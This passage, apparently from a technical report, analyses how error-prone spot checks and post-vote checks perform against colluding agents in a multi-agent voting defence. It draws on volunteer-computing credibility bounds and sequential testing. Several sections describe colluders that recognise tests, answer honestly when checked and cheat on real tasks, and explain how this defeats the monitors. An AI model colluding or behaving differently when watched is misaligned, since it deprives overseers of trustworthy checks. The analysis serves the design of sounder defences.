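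The two errors eliminate about the same number of correct outputs, although misses are four times as common as false alarms in the example. Starting from perfect spotters, each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate α lowers correct output by 0.76 points, while each point added to the miss rate β lowers it by only 0.16. A false alarm in the second check can discard any correct result, and correct results account for the equivalent of 1,035 draws. A miss in the first check can discard one only in the 225 draws where the panel is split evenly and the spotter tests a colluder.

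Wrong outputs depend mostly on misses. False alarms alone never let one through, because a second check that catches every colluder also rejects the majorities that false alarms created. When both errors are present, ties that false alarms turn into colluding majorities account for about a tenth of accepted wrong outputs, or 0.16% of all rounds. This effect is small here but would grow if colluders could recognise the second check. If they always did, β₂ would be 1 and the system would accept a wrong output in 8.5% of rounds, compared with 7.7% for four voters with no checks.

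However, those four unchecked voters would return a correct output in 59.3% of rounds and tie in 33.0%. At the example rates, the fallible defence is correct more often (68.9%) and wrong less often (1.7%).

With both kinds of error, the second check accepts the output in 70.6% of rounds (the declared success rate), and 2.4% of the accepted outputs are wrong. An accepted output is therefore still fairly trustworthy, but a rejection is much weaker evidence. About one rejection in three throws out a correct answer, whereas with perfect spotters a rejection always means that colluders won the vote. The rules still treat every rejection as proof of collusion and expel all the winners.

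### What the first check is worth in a single round

The 75.8% for perfect spotters is also the chance that three unchecked voters drawn at random give the correct answer. The two match because drawing three agents is the same as drawing four and dropping one at random. If the four are evenly split, half of these removals take out a colluder and let the honest agents win, and a perfect spotter also tests a colluder half the time. In the other half, dropping an honest agent lets the colluders win, while a perfect spotter passes the honest agent and leaves a tie.

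The first check therefore produces no more correct majorities than a smaller panel would, but it replaces some wrong majorities with ties. How much this improves the result depends on how success is measured. Dari and colleagues judged their design by the probability of accepting wrong data, which a tie does not increase. Oikarinen and Xing's reliability R counts only successful rounds, so turning a wrong output into a tie does not raise it.

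The comparison is closer still when the defence keeps the second check and drops the first. With perfect spotters, three voters followed by the second check return a correct output in 75.8% of rounds and never a wrong one, the same as the full defence with four agents. At the example rates, the three-voter version gives 72.0% correct and 4.8% wrong, against 68.9% and 1.7% for the full defence. Adding the first check and the fourth agent therefore lowers both the correct and wrong rates by 3.1 percentage points.

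The two amounts are equal whatever the error rates, as long as both checks have the same ones. A designer who considers a wrong output worse than no output should keep the first check, while one who considers them equally bad gains nothing from it in this round. The stronger reason to keep the first check is that it expels colluders from later rounds, which a one-round calculation leaves out.

### Other panel sizes

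With three agents and one spotter, a false alarm in the first check can no longer create a colluding majority. If the panel has two honest agents and one colluder, wrongly removing an honest agent leaves a tie at one vote each, because the 2025 rules require two voters to agree. A miss can now let colluders win, as a false alarm could on the panel of four. If two of the three agents are colluders, catching one forces a tie, but missing it lets the pair win. At the example rates, this smaller panel returns a correct output in 70.5% of rounds and a wrong one in 2.5%.

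The 2026 rules change the result for three agents considerably, because any flag leaves fewer than three voters and so fails the round, even if the flagged agent was a colluder. Perfect spotters would then produce a correct output only 59.3% of the time. Missing a lone colluder would help in that round, because the two honest agents would outvote it. The paper attributes some failures at very small budgets to spotters removing a colluder and leaving too few voters.

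On any panel, removing one voter can change the result only if the vote is tied or the winning side leads by one. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) uses a similar condition to prove Condorcet's jury theorem, that larger groups of independent voters, each right more often than not, are more likely to reach the right answer. In the proof, two extra voters can correct a wrong result only if the wrong side leads by one vote and both new voters are right. With several spotters, a panel can lose several voters, and two false alarms can turn an honest lead of one into a colluding lead of one.

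Close votes become less common on larger panels if most of the pool is honest. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that the chance of a correct majority rises steadily with the size of an odd panel, under the same conditions. The reasoning applies even though colluders do not choose their answers independently, because a random draw from a large pool makes each voter honest or colluding almost independently of the others. If colluders are the majority of the pool, larger panels make a correct majority less likely.

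If the master agent draws eight agents instead of four from the pool of 15, a direct count shows that the share of evenly split draws falls from 33.0% to 16.3%. With eight agents, one spotter and the example rates, the system returns a correct output in 83.9% of rounds and a wrong one in 0.5%. Misses in the first check prevent a correct majority in 1.6% of rounds, down from 3.3% with four agents. But false alarms in the second check reject a correct output in 4.4% of rounds, up from 3.6%, because there are more correct outputs to reject.

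A larger panel therefore reduces the harm from errors before the vote but does not protect against a false alarm after it. The second check tests one winner however many agents voted, so the chance of accepting a correct output cannot exceed 1 − α. At the example false-alarm rate, even a panel with no colluders loses one round in twenty this way.

Whether the two checks err independently makes little difference in a single round. Suppose they don't, and each colluder has a 20% chance of being one that passes every check, while each honest agent has a 5% chance of being one that fails every check. For the panel of four, correct outputs rise from 68.9% to 69.6%, because an honest agent that passed the first check will also pass the second. Wrong outputs rise from 1.7% to 2.0%, because a colluder that passed once will pass again. The differences are small because the two checks often test different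 agents, and no agent faces more than two checks in a round.

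## What the errors do over many rounds

In a single round, a spotter's error spoils at most one result. Over many rounds, a colluder that passes one check can still fail a later one, but an honest agent that a spotter wrongly flags is permanently removed.

Oikarinen and Xing's simulations leave out spotter errors, so the figures below are new calculations from their published rules, except where a source is named. These calculations use the same assumptions as the one-round calculation and, unless stated otherwise, its example rates of α = 5% and β = 20%. In them, all agents have equal scores unless scores are given, and no new agents join the pool.

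### A miss delays removal

At the starting settings, the master agent selects four of the 15 agents and its one spotter tests one of the four. Each agent therefore has a 1 in 15 chance of facing the first check in any round. A colluder that faces it fails with probability 1 − β, so the first check catches a given colluder after an average of

15 / (1 − β) rounds.

That is 15 rounds with perfect spotters and about 19 with a miss rate of 20%. In the formula, the pool stays in its starting state. Colluders usually leave sooner, because the second check and lost votes also remove some of them and the master agent adds spotters after a failed round.

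Higher miss rates make the delay much longer. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tested detectors on committees of AI agents, scoring the detectors before the vote so that they could not rely on the colluders' votes. When set to flag 1% of honest cases, one trained detector caught 7% of collusion attempts and another caught 45%. These detectors classify whole episodes, not single agents, so they are only a rough guide to spot checks. But if a first check had the same miss rates, it would take an average of 214 rounds to catch a given colluder at the first detector's rate and 33 at the second's. The chance that a colluder gets through 60 rounds of first checks would be 76% at the first rate and 16% at the second, compared with 1.6% for perfect spotters.

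A miss at the second check delays the colluders' removal and also rewards them. Suppose three colluders outvote one honest agent in the opening round and the second check passes them. Each of the three goes from 5 points to 8, and the honest agent drops to 3. The five colluders in the pool now hold 41% of all points, up from 33%, so the master agent will select them more often. The three winners will leave the pool on their fourth lost vote instead of their third, while the honest agent will leave on its second.

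At the example rates, the second check accepts a colluding majority in only 1.7% of opening rounds, and later checks can still catch those colluders. Misses become permanent only if the same colluders pass every check, for instance because they recognise the tests.

### A false alarm is permanent

A false alarm at the first check removes one honest agent from the pool, while one at the second check removes the whole winning group, which can be four of the ten honest agents. If every round had an honest majority, the chance of losing at least one whole group this way in n rounds would be 1 − (1 − α)^n.

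The table gives this chance for the 60 rounds of the standard experiment. The other two columns are for a pool of ten honest agents, after all the colluders have gone. For these columns, we assume that the master agent uses one spotter in every round and selects four agents, or all the remaining agents if there are fewer than four.

| False-alarm rate α | At least one mass exclusion in 60 rounds | Honest pool empty within 60 rounds | Average rounds until the pool is empty |
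|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.8% | almost never | about 2,250 |
| 1% | 45% | 3% | 225 |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 46 |

So at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the defence would usually destroy even a pool with no colluders before the experiment ended, and nothing in the published rules prevents this.

Each mistake does more damage when the panel is larger. Panels of eight gave better results than panels of four in a single round, but a false alarm after a unanimous vote of eight expels all eight agents. In the pool of ten honest agents, the average loss rises from 0.25 agents per round with a panel of four to 0.45 with a panel of eight.

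False alarms also help any colluders still in the pool. In the opening round, colluders hold a majority on 7.7% of possible panels. If a false alarm then expels four honest winners, five colluders and six honest agents remain, and the figure rises to 19.7%. Losing four more honest agents would leave two and raise the figure to 71%.

Measurements from volunteer computing show that permanent bans can exclude many honest participants. *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* (Kondo, Araujo and colleagues, 2006) analysed three months of results from about 600 computers. On average, only 0.2% of a computer's results were wrong, but about 35% of the computers returned at least one wrong result. The researchers estimated that banning every computer at its first error, and discarding its earlier work, would cut the project's valid output by about 40%. Banning only the worst tenth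 of the computers that made errors, which produced 70% of the errors, would have cut valid output by less than 5%.

The study could not tell malicious errors from accidental ones, but Kondo and colleagues warn that banning computers that err rarely and unintentionally may do harm. They also found that errors came in bursts between long clean periods, and that about half the computers that erred in one period had not erred in the period before. A single failed test may therefore come from a normally reliable computer during a burst of errors. An error rate of 0.2%, taken as a value of α, would give an 11% chance of at least one mass exclusion in 60 rounds. Unlike a volunteer project, which can replace the computers it bans, the pools in Oikarinen and Xing's experiments are closed.

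### Flags become less reliable as the pool is cleaned

The first check's false-alarm rate may stay the same while the meaning of a flag changes. If a pool has M colluders and H honest agents, all equally likely to face the check, the share of flagged agents that are colluders is

M(1 − β) / [M(1 − β) + Hα].

Flags become less reliable as the defence removes colluders. With five colluders and ten honest agents, the share of flags that are correct is 4 / 4.5, or 89%. Once four of the colluders have gone, it is 0.8 / 1.3, or 62%. After the last one leaves, every flag is a false alarm.

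Medical testing has the same problem. *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023), guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO), includes modelled results for a procedure that diagnoses HIV after two positive tests. If 10% of the people tested have HIV, 99.6% of positive diagnoses are correct. If only 0.5% have it, the figure falls to 91.2%. False positives hardly change, at 43 and 48 per 100,000 people tested, but total positive diagnoses fall from 9,922 to 542. As testing programmes find more people with HIV, fewer undiagnosed cases remain, so WHO now recommends requiring three consecutive positive tests for a diagnosis everywhere.

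The effect is strong when colluders are rare from the start. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), which studies reviewers who collude by bidding for each other's papers, made colluders 5% of the reviewer pool and set each detector to a false-alarm rate of 5%. Even if a detector caught every colluder, only 51% of its flags would be correct. The study's best F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of colluders found, was 0.322 out of a possible 1. At these rates, that score corresponds to finding about 37% of the colluders, with about 28% of flags correct.

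A flag is more likely to be wrong than right when the ratio of colluders to honest agents is below α / (1 − β), which is 1 to 16 at the example rates. The standard pool in Oikarinen and Xing's 2026 paper has 100 honest agents and 50 colluders. If all the honest agents stayed, most flags would be wrong once six or fewer colluders were left.

Credibility scores make that point come sooner. Honest agents that have won votes have more points, so the master agent selects them, and spotters test them, more often. M and H in the formula should therefore be the total points of each group. Suppose ten honest agents have each won two votes and have 11 points each, while the last colluder still has its original 5. The share of correct flags is then 42%, compared with 62% if M and H count agents instead of points.

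The second check makes the balance even worse because it expels whole groups. The next table shows how many agents the two checks together expel in an average round with one spotter and a panel of four.

| Agents in the pool | Colluders expelled per round | Honest agents expelled per round |
|---|---|---|
| 5 colluders, 10 honest | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1 colluder, 10 honest | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| No colluders, 10 honest | 0 | 0.25 |

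The checks expel three colluders for every honest agent at the start, but three honest agents for every colluder once only one colluder is left. A lone colluder on a panel of four never wins the vote, so every flag at the second check is false. Because a lone colluder is close to harmless and lost votes would eventually remove it anyway, the checks at this stage do far more damage than it could.

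### How failed rounds bring more checks

The master agent in the 2025 design uses more spotters after a failed round. It cannot distinguish a round that colluders won from one in which the second check wrongly rejected an honest majority, so false alarms lead to more checks, which produce more false alarms. In a pool of honest agents, going from one spotter to two doubles the expected number of false alarms at the first check, from 0.05 to 0.10 per round.

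On its own, this feedback is weak, because a successful round removes the extra spotter and, at α = 5%, an honest pool succeeds in 95% of rounds. If each failure adds one spotter and each success removes one, the long-run average is only 1.06 spotters, compared with the minimum of one. Even at α = 20%, it is about 1.3.

The loss of honest agents feeds back more strongly. At the example rates, the chance of failure in the opening round is 29%. If a false alarm has expelled four honest agents and all five colluders remain, the chance of failure with one spotter is 45%, because ties and colluding majorities are more common. The master agent will then often take extra spotters. These are useful because many colluders remain, but the false alarm created part of the need for them.

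The learning version in the 2026 paper could react similarly, because wrongly and correctly rejected unanimous votes produce the same low task success score. A master agent that learned from perfect spotters to treat this score as a sign of collusion would have no basis for attributing it to a spotter's error.

### When too few voters remain

The 2026 rules require three voters, so a false alarm at the first check can also stop the vote. With three agents and one spotter, the smallest allocation allowed, a single flag is enough. The other two agents return to the pool with their scores unchanged, but the flagged agent is permanently removed.

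This already affects the published results, in which every flag is correct. When Oikarinen and Xing raised the budget from 7 to 8 and then 9, reliability fell from 0.881 to 0.871 and then 0.860. They attribute this to the second spotter that the extra money pays for. In another experiment, reliability rose slightly when resource agents became more expensive, and they suggest that the master agent had switched from two spotters to one.

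This problem ends once the colluders are gone if the spotters are perfect, but continues if they are fallible. If three honest agents face N_s spotters, the round succeeds only if neither the spotters nor the second check raises a false alarm, which has probability (1 − α)^(N_s + 1). At α = 5%, that is 90% with one spotter, 86% with two and 81% with three. A fourth agent would raise the figure for one spotter to 95%, because the panel could then lose a member and still vote. But the learned policy earns a bonus for unspent budget, which favours leaving the fourth agent out.

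The larger pool in the 2026 paper runs out more slowly, but it still runs out. With three honest agents and one spotter in every round, a 5% false-alarm rate would expel about 48 of the 100 honest agents over the standard 250 rounds.

### Do harsher penalties still help?

Both papers report that the system does better when agents lose more points for voting with the minority. In the 2025 paper, with the gain fixed at 3 points, Oikarinen and Xing found that raising the loss from 1 point to 5 increased reliability from 0.9886 to 0.9931. That increase amounts to about a quarter of a round in a run of 60.

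When spotters are perfect and honest agents are almost always right, this penalty nearly always falls on agents that voted against a correct answer, because the second check rejects every colluding majority. When spotters make mistakes, the check accepts some colluding majorities, and the honest agents that voted against them lose points.

The share of lost-vote penalties that falls on honest agents depends heavily on the pool. With five colluders in a pool of 15, it is about one in 30 in the opening round. It would be one in seven if colluders always recognised the second check, and one in three with ten colluders in the pool and the usual error rates.

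How long these mistakes matter depends on the size of the penalty. An agent that starts with 5 points and loses 2 for each lost vote can be wrongly penalised twice and stay in the pool. If it loses 5 for each lost vote, the first wrong penalty takes it to zero. The 2026 paper mentions the risk of over-penalising honest agents that vote incorrectly. But in both papers, the experiments on penalties use honest agents that are right 99.99% of the time, so the risk barely appears in the results.

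Harsher penalties for lost votes may still be worthwhile when colluders are a clear minority. In the opening round with five colluders, these penalties hit about 29 colluders for every honest agent, while the two checks expel only three for every honest agent. Setting every winner's score to zero after a single failed check looks like the most dangerous penalty, and neither paper varies it. At α = 1%, that rule would wrongly reject an average of 0.6 honest majorities in 60 rounds. This is more than twice the quarter of a round gained from harsher scoring, before counting the honest agents lost with each rejection.

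### Can one honest agent still carry the system?

The 2025 paper reports a reliability of 0.936 with 14 colluders in a pool of 15, but this result depends on the one honest agent never failing a check.

Once the honest agent is alone, it faces two checks in every round, because it is the only agent available for the first check and the only voter available for the second. One false alarm at either check empties the pool. The next table shows the effect of false alarms over the last 56 rounds, assuming that the checks remove all 14 colluders in the first four rounds, as in the rough count for perfect spotters, and that the honest agent is still in the pool after those four rounds.

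| False-alarm rate α | Honest agent survives to the end | Average successful rounds out of 60 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 56 | 0.93 |
| 0.1% | 89% | 53 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 32% | 33 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 9 | 0.15 |

These figures are optimistic because they leave out misses. Clearing the pool in four rounds requires the second check to catch a colluding majority every time, and the probability of that is 41% when β is 20%. Each miss leaves up to four colluders in the pool with 3 more points each.

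The 2026 version can tolerate even fewer errors because it needs three agents to vote. With 147 colluders among 150 agents, its reliability is 0.405 even with perfect spotters. If only three honest agents are left, all three have to take part in every round, and the first false alarm stops the system permanently. With one spotter and α = 1%, that false alarm would come after about 50 rounds on average.

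## How far to trust an agent that has passed fallible checks

An agent still in the pool after many rounds has usually passed several checks, but its credibility score in Oikarinen and Xing's defence does not measure how likely its next answer is to be right. An agent can reach 11 points by winning two votes without facing a spotter.

Volunteer computing has a measure for that chance, called credibility. Sarmenta defined it as the probability that a result is correct, given the checks and votes so far. The system keeps collecting results for a task and checking the workers until the credibility of the leading result reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 99%, at most 1% of accepted results should be wrong on average. This limit is only as reliable as the credibility estimate, which originally assumed perfect checks.

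### What passing perfect checks proves

Suppose a fraction f of the agents are saboteurs. Each gives a wrong answer with probability s, on tests and real tasks alike, while honest agents are always right. The system permanently excludes any agent that fails a check. An honest agent is then certain to pass k checks, and a saboteur passes them all with probability (1 − s)^k. If an agent has passed k checks, the chance that its next result is wrong is

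s·f·(1 − s)^k / [(1 − f) + f·(1 − s)^k].

The system does not know s, so it needs a limit that holds whatever s is. Watanabe, Fukushi and colleagues (2012), in *An Extension of Credibility Formula in Desktop Grid to Different Workers' Performance*, set out the steps. Removing the second term of the denominator makes the fraction slightly larger and leaves f / (1 − f) times s(1 − s)^k. That last expression is largest when s = 1 / (k + 1), and its value there is always below 1 / (ke), where e is about 2.718. This gives Sarmenta's bound:

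chance of a wrong result < f / (1 − f) · 1 / (ke).

If a fifth of the agents are saboteurs, meeting a 1% target takes ten checks. Nine give a bound of 1.02%, and ten give 0.92%.

The most damaging saboteur for a system that makes ten checks is one that cheats on one task in eleven, which has a 39% chance of passing all ten. A saboteur that always cheats fails its first check, and one that cheats once in a thousand tasks nearly always survives but does little damage. The most damaging cheating rate falls as the number of checks rises, so halving the bound takes twice as many checks.

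The bound is also more informative about results than about agents. If 20 of 100 agents are saboteurs that cheat on one task in eleven, all 80 honest agents and about eight saboteurs remain after ten perfect checks each. Nearly 9% of the survivors are then saboteurs, but only 0.8% of the survivors' results are wrong.

Those eight matter if they can change their behaviour, because the bound assumes a constant cheating rate. If all 20 saboteurs answered honestly through ten checks and then cheated every time, a fifth of the results would be wrong, about twenty times the target.

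### From trusted agents to trusted votes

Credibility-based voting gives more weight to agents with better records. It groups matching answers to a task, then calculates how likely each group is to be right from the credibility of the agents in it and of those that disagree.

Suppose two agents agree, a third disagrees, and each has a credibility of 0.9. There are three possibilities:

- the pair is right and the third agent wrong: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081
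- the third agent is right and the pair wrong: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009
- all three are wrong: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The pair's answer therefore has a credibility of 0.081 / 0.091, or 89%. If the threshold is 95%, the system asks a fourth agent. If that agent also has a credibility of 0.9 and agrees with the pair, the answer's credibility rises to 98.6% and the system accepts it. The method saves work because an agent with a credibility above 95% can settle a task alone.

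The multiplication is valid only if agents go wrong independently, and colluders may not. If each saboteur in the pool of 88 above decides for itself when to cheat, two survivors are both wrong on about one task in 16,000. If the saboteurs all cheat on the same tasks, the figure is about one in 1,400. Each saboteur still cheats on one task in eleven and passes checks as often as before, so its individual credibility is unchanged. But the multiplication now understates the chance that both survivors are wrong by a factor of about eleven, so it overstates the pair's credibility.

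Credibility-based voting also takes time to run. In *A Reliable Volunteer Computing System with Credibility-based Voting*, Sakai and Fukushi (2016) built it into a working server and found that the voting procedure was the most time-consuming step on a network with little delay.

### Extending the bound to fallible checks

The credibility formula that Watanabe and Fukushi developed for imperfect checks has a form for check-by-voting, which Watanabe and colleagues print in their simulation study of colluding attacks. If a worker has been on the winning side of k votes, its credibility is

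1 − f / (1 − f) · max{ 1 / [ke(1 − ε)], ε^k }.

Here f is the largest fraction of saboteurs that the designer considers possible, and ε is the acceptable error rate, which stands in for the chance that a vote is wrong. The first term in the braces is Sarmenta's 1 / (ke), enlarged because a cheating worker can now pass a check. The second term is the chance that a worker which always cheats wins k votes in a row. The second term is never larger than the first, so leaving it out would not change any worker's credibility.

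This formula applies to a check that misses wrong answers with probability ε and never raises a false alarm. But a wrong vote can also put honest workers in the minority, and the system then excludes them, so a fuller formula has to include both kinds of error.

Let a spotter flag a right answer with probability α and pass a wrong one with probability β. (For a colluder that always cheats, this β is the usual miss rate. One that cheats only sometimes will also pass many checks by answering correctly.) An honest agent passes a check with probability 1 − α, and a saboteur passes with probability

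(1 − s)(1 − α) + sβ = (1 − α) − s(1 − α − β).

Applying Sarmenta's argument to these two probabilities, instead of to 1 and 1 − s, gives

chance of a wrong result < f / (1 − f) · (1 − α) / [ke(1 − α − β)].

This extension is a direct calculation, not a result taken from the papers. With perfect checks it becomes Sarmenta's bound, and with α = 0 and β = ε it gives the first term of the formula for votes.

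The worst cheating rate is now (1 − α) / [(k + 1)(1 − α − β)]. For very poor checks and small k, this comes out above 1, which is impossible. The worst saboteur is then one that always cheats, and the bound can be tightened to

f / (1 − f) · [β / (1 − α)]^k.

For example, with α = 5% and β = 80%, constant cheating is the worst case for up to five checks. If a fifth of the agents sabotage, the general bound after two checks is 29% and the tighter one is 18%.

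The formula for constant cheating also applies when colluders are known to cheat every time, as in Oikarinen and Xing's simulations. Such colluders are much easier to remove. If the error rates are α = 5% and β = 20%, three checks bring the chance of a wrong result well below 1%, and if the checks are perfect, one is enough.

### Misses weaken trust, and false alarms remove the trusted

A system that must allow for occasional cheating needs many more checks. At the same example rates, the factor (1 − α) / (1 − α − β) is 0.95 / 0.75, or 1.27, so reaching the 1% target takes 12 checks instead of ten. Only 54% of honest agents would pass all 12.

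The table gives the number of checks for other error rates, again with a fifth of the agents sabotaging and a target of 1%.

| False-alarm rate α | Miss rate β | Checks needed | Honest agents that pass them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10 | 100% |
| 5% | 0% | 10 | 60% |
| 0% | 20% | 12 | 100% |
| 5% | 20% | 12 | 54% |
| 1% | 50% | 19 | 83% |
| 5% | 50% | 20 | 36% |
| 5% | 80% | 59 | 5% |

False alarms alone do not change the number of checks needed. A saboteur that answers a test correctly is as likely to be wrongly flagged as an honest agent, so false alarms shrink both groups and leave the proportion of saboteurs almost unchanged. Misses help only saboteurs, so they make a passed check weaker evidence of honesty.

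In the pool of 100 agents, 12 fallible checks at the example rates leave about 43 honest agents and four saboteurs, while ten perfect checks leave 80 and eight. The proportion of saboteurs is nearly the same, but the fallible checks leave only about half as many agents to do the work.

Misses and false alarms are worse together than either is alone, because misses make more checks necessary and each additional check gives honest agents another chance to fail. In the last row, agents must pass so many checks that a 5% false-alarm rate removes almost every honest agent.

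A designer who wrongly assumes the checks are perfect will stop after ten checks. At the example rates, the true bound is 1.2%, only slightly above the target. If β were 90% and α still 5%, the bound would be 17.5%, and ten passed checks would give little reason to trust the agent.

This much evidence would be hard to gather under Oikarinen and Xing's defence. In a pool of ten honest agents with one spotter, two agents face a check in each round, one before the vote and one after it. Each agent therefore faces a check about once every five rounds, so 12 checks would take about 60 rounds, the full length of the standard experiment. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, false alarms empty that pool after 46 rounds on average, so most agents would be removed before they had passed 12 checks.

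All these figures assume that errors are independent from one check to the next. Suppose instead that two of the 20 saboteurs recognise every test, answer it correctly and cheat on all real tasks. They will pass checks as often as honest agents do. Once the other saboteurs have gone, these two will produce about 2.4% of the results, all of them wrong, and more checks will not bring the error down to 1%.

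### Counting the colluders' share of the work

In the bound, f is the fraction of agents that are saboteurs, but the fraction of results that saboteurs produce is what matters. The two fractions are equal only if every agent does the same amount of work.

In their paper on workers of different speeds, Watanabe and colleagues therefore replaced f with the largest share of the work that saboteurs could do. The system cannot identify the saboteurs, so it uses the worst case, in which they are the fastest workers. If 30% of workers are saboteurs and they are ten times as fast as the rest, they return 81% of the results.

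The researchers tested this in simulations with 100 workers, 30 of them saboteurs that cheated on a tenth of their tasks. Caught saboteurs could return under a new name, so the system used a weaker bound, f / k. The original formula exceeded the 5% error target once saboteurs were at least five times as fast as honest workers. The extended formula met the target at every speed tested, but the computation took about 1.5 to 2 times as long because each worker needed more passed checks to earn the same trust.

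Oikarinen and Xing's credibility scores have a similar effect to speed, because agents with more points do more of the work. If the second check misses three winning colluders in the opening round, the coalition's share of the points rises from 33% to 41%. The factor f / (1 − f) then rises from 0.50 to 0.71, so an agent would need to pass about 42% more checks to earn the same credibility. A single miss therefore weakens the evidence that each agent is honest, even for agents that took no part in the round.

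### Using votes as checks

Votes can check workers far more often than tests with known answers can. In Sarmenta's simulation of this use of votes, a fifth of the workers were saboteurs, who could rejoin under new names. The system still reached an error rate of one in a million with just over 2.5 times the basic work.

The formula for votes does not account for collusion. It assumes that a vote is wrong no more often than the acceptable error rate ε. If colluders make wrong votes more common than that, the formula will give them too much credibility, which helps them win later votes.

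Watanabe and colleagues used simulations to test whether this happens. They gave 100 workers up to 10,000 jobs over 100 time steps, each worker completing one job per step. Up to 35 workers were saboteurs, the maximum the formula allowed for. A saboteur cheated with probability s. When it cheated, it gave the coalition's agreed wrong answer with probability c and a random wrong answer otherwise. The researchers varied both probabilities from 0 to 1 and compared check-by-voting with a simple rule that accepts the first two matching results.

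With 35 saboteurs, check-by-voting met both the 5% target and a 1% target, no matter how often the saboteurs colluded. The simple rule exceeded 5% under heavy collusion and has no target to adjust.

Check-by-voting, the safer method, also finished more jobs. With 35 saboteurs that always cheated, the simple rule completed between 2,500 and 3,200 jobs, depending on how often they colluded. It cannot complete more than 5,000, because each job needs at least two results. Check-by-voting completed about 6,500 with the 5% target and 5,800 with the 1% target. In 100 steps, 65 honest workers can produce about 6,500 results, so most jobs must have needed only one result with the 5% target.

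Under the formula, a stricter target reduces output because a worker must win more votes before the system will accept its result alone. With f at 35%, it needs five votes at the 5% target but 21 at the 1% target. Until then, its jobs also need results from other workers, and a short project may end before workers have done enough jobs alone to make up for this extra work. Watanabe, Fukushi and Kameyama (2011), in *Adaptive Group-Based Job Scheduling for High Performance and Reliable Volunteer Computing*, found that existing ways of assigning jobs worked poorly with check-by-voting when deadlines were short, and improved the results by giving jobs to groups of workers.

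The number of completed jobs hardly changed as c increased, which suggests that colluders seldom got many honest workers excluded. Such exclusions could also have reduced output, since a worker that loses a vote receives no more jobs.

The error rate of check-by-voting peaks at two cheating rates, and one of them, 20%, is close to what the bound predicts. A worker that has won five votes can settle a job alone, and the most harmful cheating rate for a worker facing five such checks is 1 / (6 × 0.95), or 17.5%. The match may be a coincidence, and Watanabe and colleagues left the exact cause to later work.

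The bound does not predict the second peak, at constant cheating, because it treats the chance of a wrong vote as fixed, whereas in the simulations that chance depended on the saboteurs. The error rate began to rise again when they cheated on more than about 70% of jobs. The researchers suggest that enough wrong answers then matched to win more of the votes. A designer who relied only on the bound, or tested only constant cheating, would therefore miss one of the two peaks.

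These results depend on colluders being a minority. With 35 saboteurs in 100 workers, at most 35% of all results are wrong, so a coalition that wins the vote on one job is likely to lose on others. Each loss triggers a recount that overturns some of the votes the coalition had won, which exposes more of its members and leads to more recounts.

If colluders produced most of the results, the same process would work against the honest workers, who would lose most votes. Each recount would then cancel correct results and give the coalition more victories. The simulations used at most 35 saboteurs, so they did not test this case. Silaghi reports a similar limit for another defence against colluding volunteers, which was effective in simulations when honest computers were in the majority.

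## Choosing the number of checks and the penalty

A designer who cannot get a more accurate spotter can still choose how many failed tests lead to a penalty and what that penalty is. Oikarinen and Xing's defence permanently excludes an agent after one failed test. Other choices do much less harm to honest agents.

The figures below are new calculations except where a source is named, and they again use the example rates of α = 5% and β = 20%. They assume that errors are independent from one test to the next. Repeating tests helps much less if spotters share blind spots.

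### Testing an agent more than once

Suppose a spotter gives an agent three tests and flags it only if it fails at least two. The chance of flagging an honest agent is then 3α²(1 − α) + α³, or 0.7%, and the chance of missing a colluder is 3β²(1 − β) + β³, or 10.4%. Both error rates fall, and Youden's index rises from 0.75 to 0.89. Other rules reduce one error rate but increase the other.

| Rule for flagging an agent | False alarms | Misses | Youden's index |
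|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a single test | 5% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Fails either of two tests | 9.8% | 4% | 0.86 |
| Fails both of two tests | 0.25% | 36% | 0.64 |
| Fails at least two of three | 0.7% | 10.4% | 0.89 |
| Fails any of three | 14.3% | 0.8% | 0.85 |

Extra tests cost money that could pay for voters. Under the standard budget of 10, using three spotters instead of one leaves three resource agents instead of four. Oikarinen and Xing varied the price of spotters while keeping resource agents at 2 each. Reliability was 0.990 when a spotter cost 1, 0.986 when it cost 2 and 0.880 when it cost 3. At a price of 3, hiring two spotters leaves only two resource agents. The fall in reliability comes from the budget alone, because these spotters made no errors.

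The master agent can send three spotters to the same agent and require two failures, or send each to a different agent, as the published rules do. The next table compares these options in the opening round, with 5 colluders in a pool of 15 and the 2025 voting rules. The last two columns count only agents removed by the first check.

| First check | Correct output accepted | Wrong output accepted | Colluders removed | Honest agents removed |
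|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 spotter, 4 agents | 68.9% | 1.7% | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| 3 spotters on one of 3 agents | 71.8% | 2.2% | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| 3 spotters on 3 different agents | 83.7% | 0.5% | 0.80 | 0.100 |

Spreading the three spotters out is much better for this round because it tests every voter, but it also removes about twenty times as many honest agents as sending all three to one agent. Losing those honest agents is reasonable while colluders make up a third of the pool, but it achieves little once almost all the colluders are gone. A master agent that expects few remaining colluders should therefore use its spotters to confirm suspicions instead of testing more agents.

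### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A fixed number of tests wastes effort on clear cases. If an agent fails its first two tests under the two-in-three rule, the third cannot change the verdict. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a more general method, the sequential probability ratio test, in which the tester decides after each result whether to stop or continue.

The method keeps a running ratio, starting at 1, that measures how much better the results fit a colluder than an honest agent. A colluder fails a test with probability 0.80 and an honest agent with probability 0.05, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. A colluder passes with probability 0.20 and an honest agent with probability 0.95, so each pass divides the ratio by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75.

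The designer chooses target error rates, here 1% for excluding an honest agent and 1% for clearing a colluder. Wald's limits on the likelihood ratio are then (1 − 0.01) / 0.01 = 99 for exclusion and 1/99 for clearance. Two straight failures raise the ratio to 256 and exclude the agent, while three straight passes lower it to 1/107 and clear the agent. Mixed results take longer. An agent that fails its first test needs five passes in a row to be cleared, and one that fails, passes and fails again has a ratio of 54, so testing continues.

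Calculated by following every possible sequence of results, the actual error rates are 0.35% of honest agents excluded and 0.9% of colluders cleared. The method takes an average of 3.5 tests for an honest agent and 3.0 for a colluder. If every agent took the same number of tests, each would need seven to bring both error rates below 1%.

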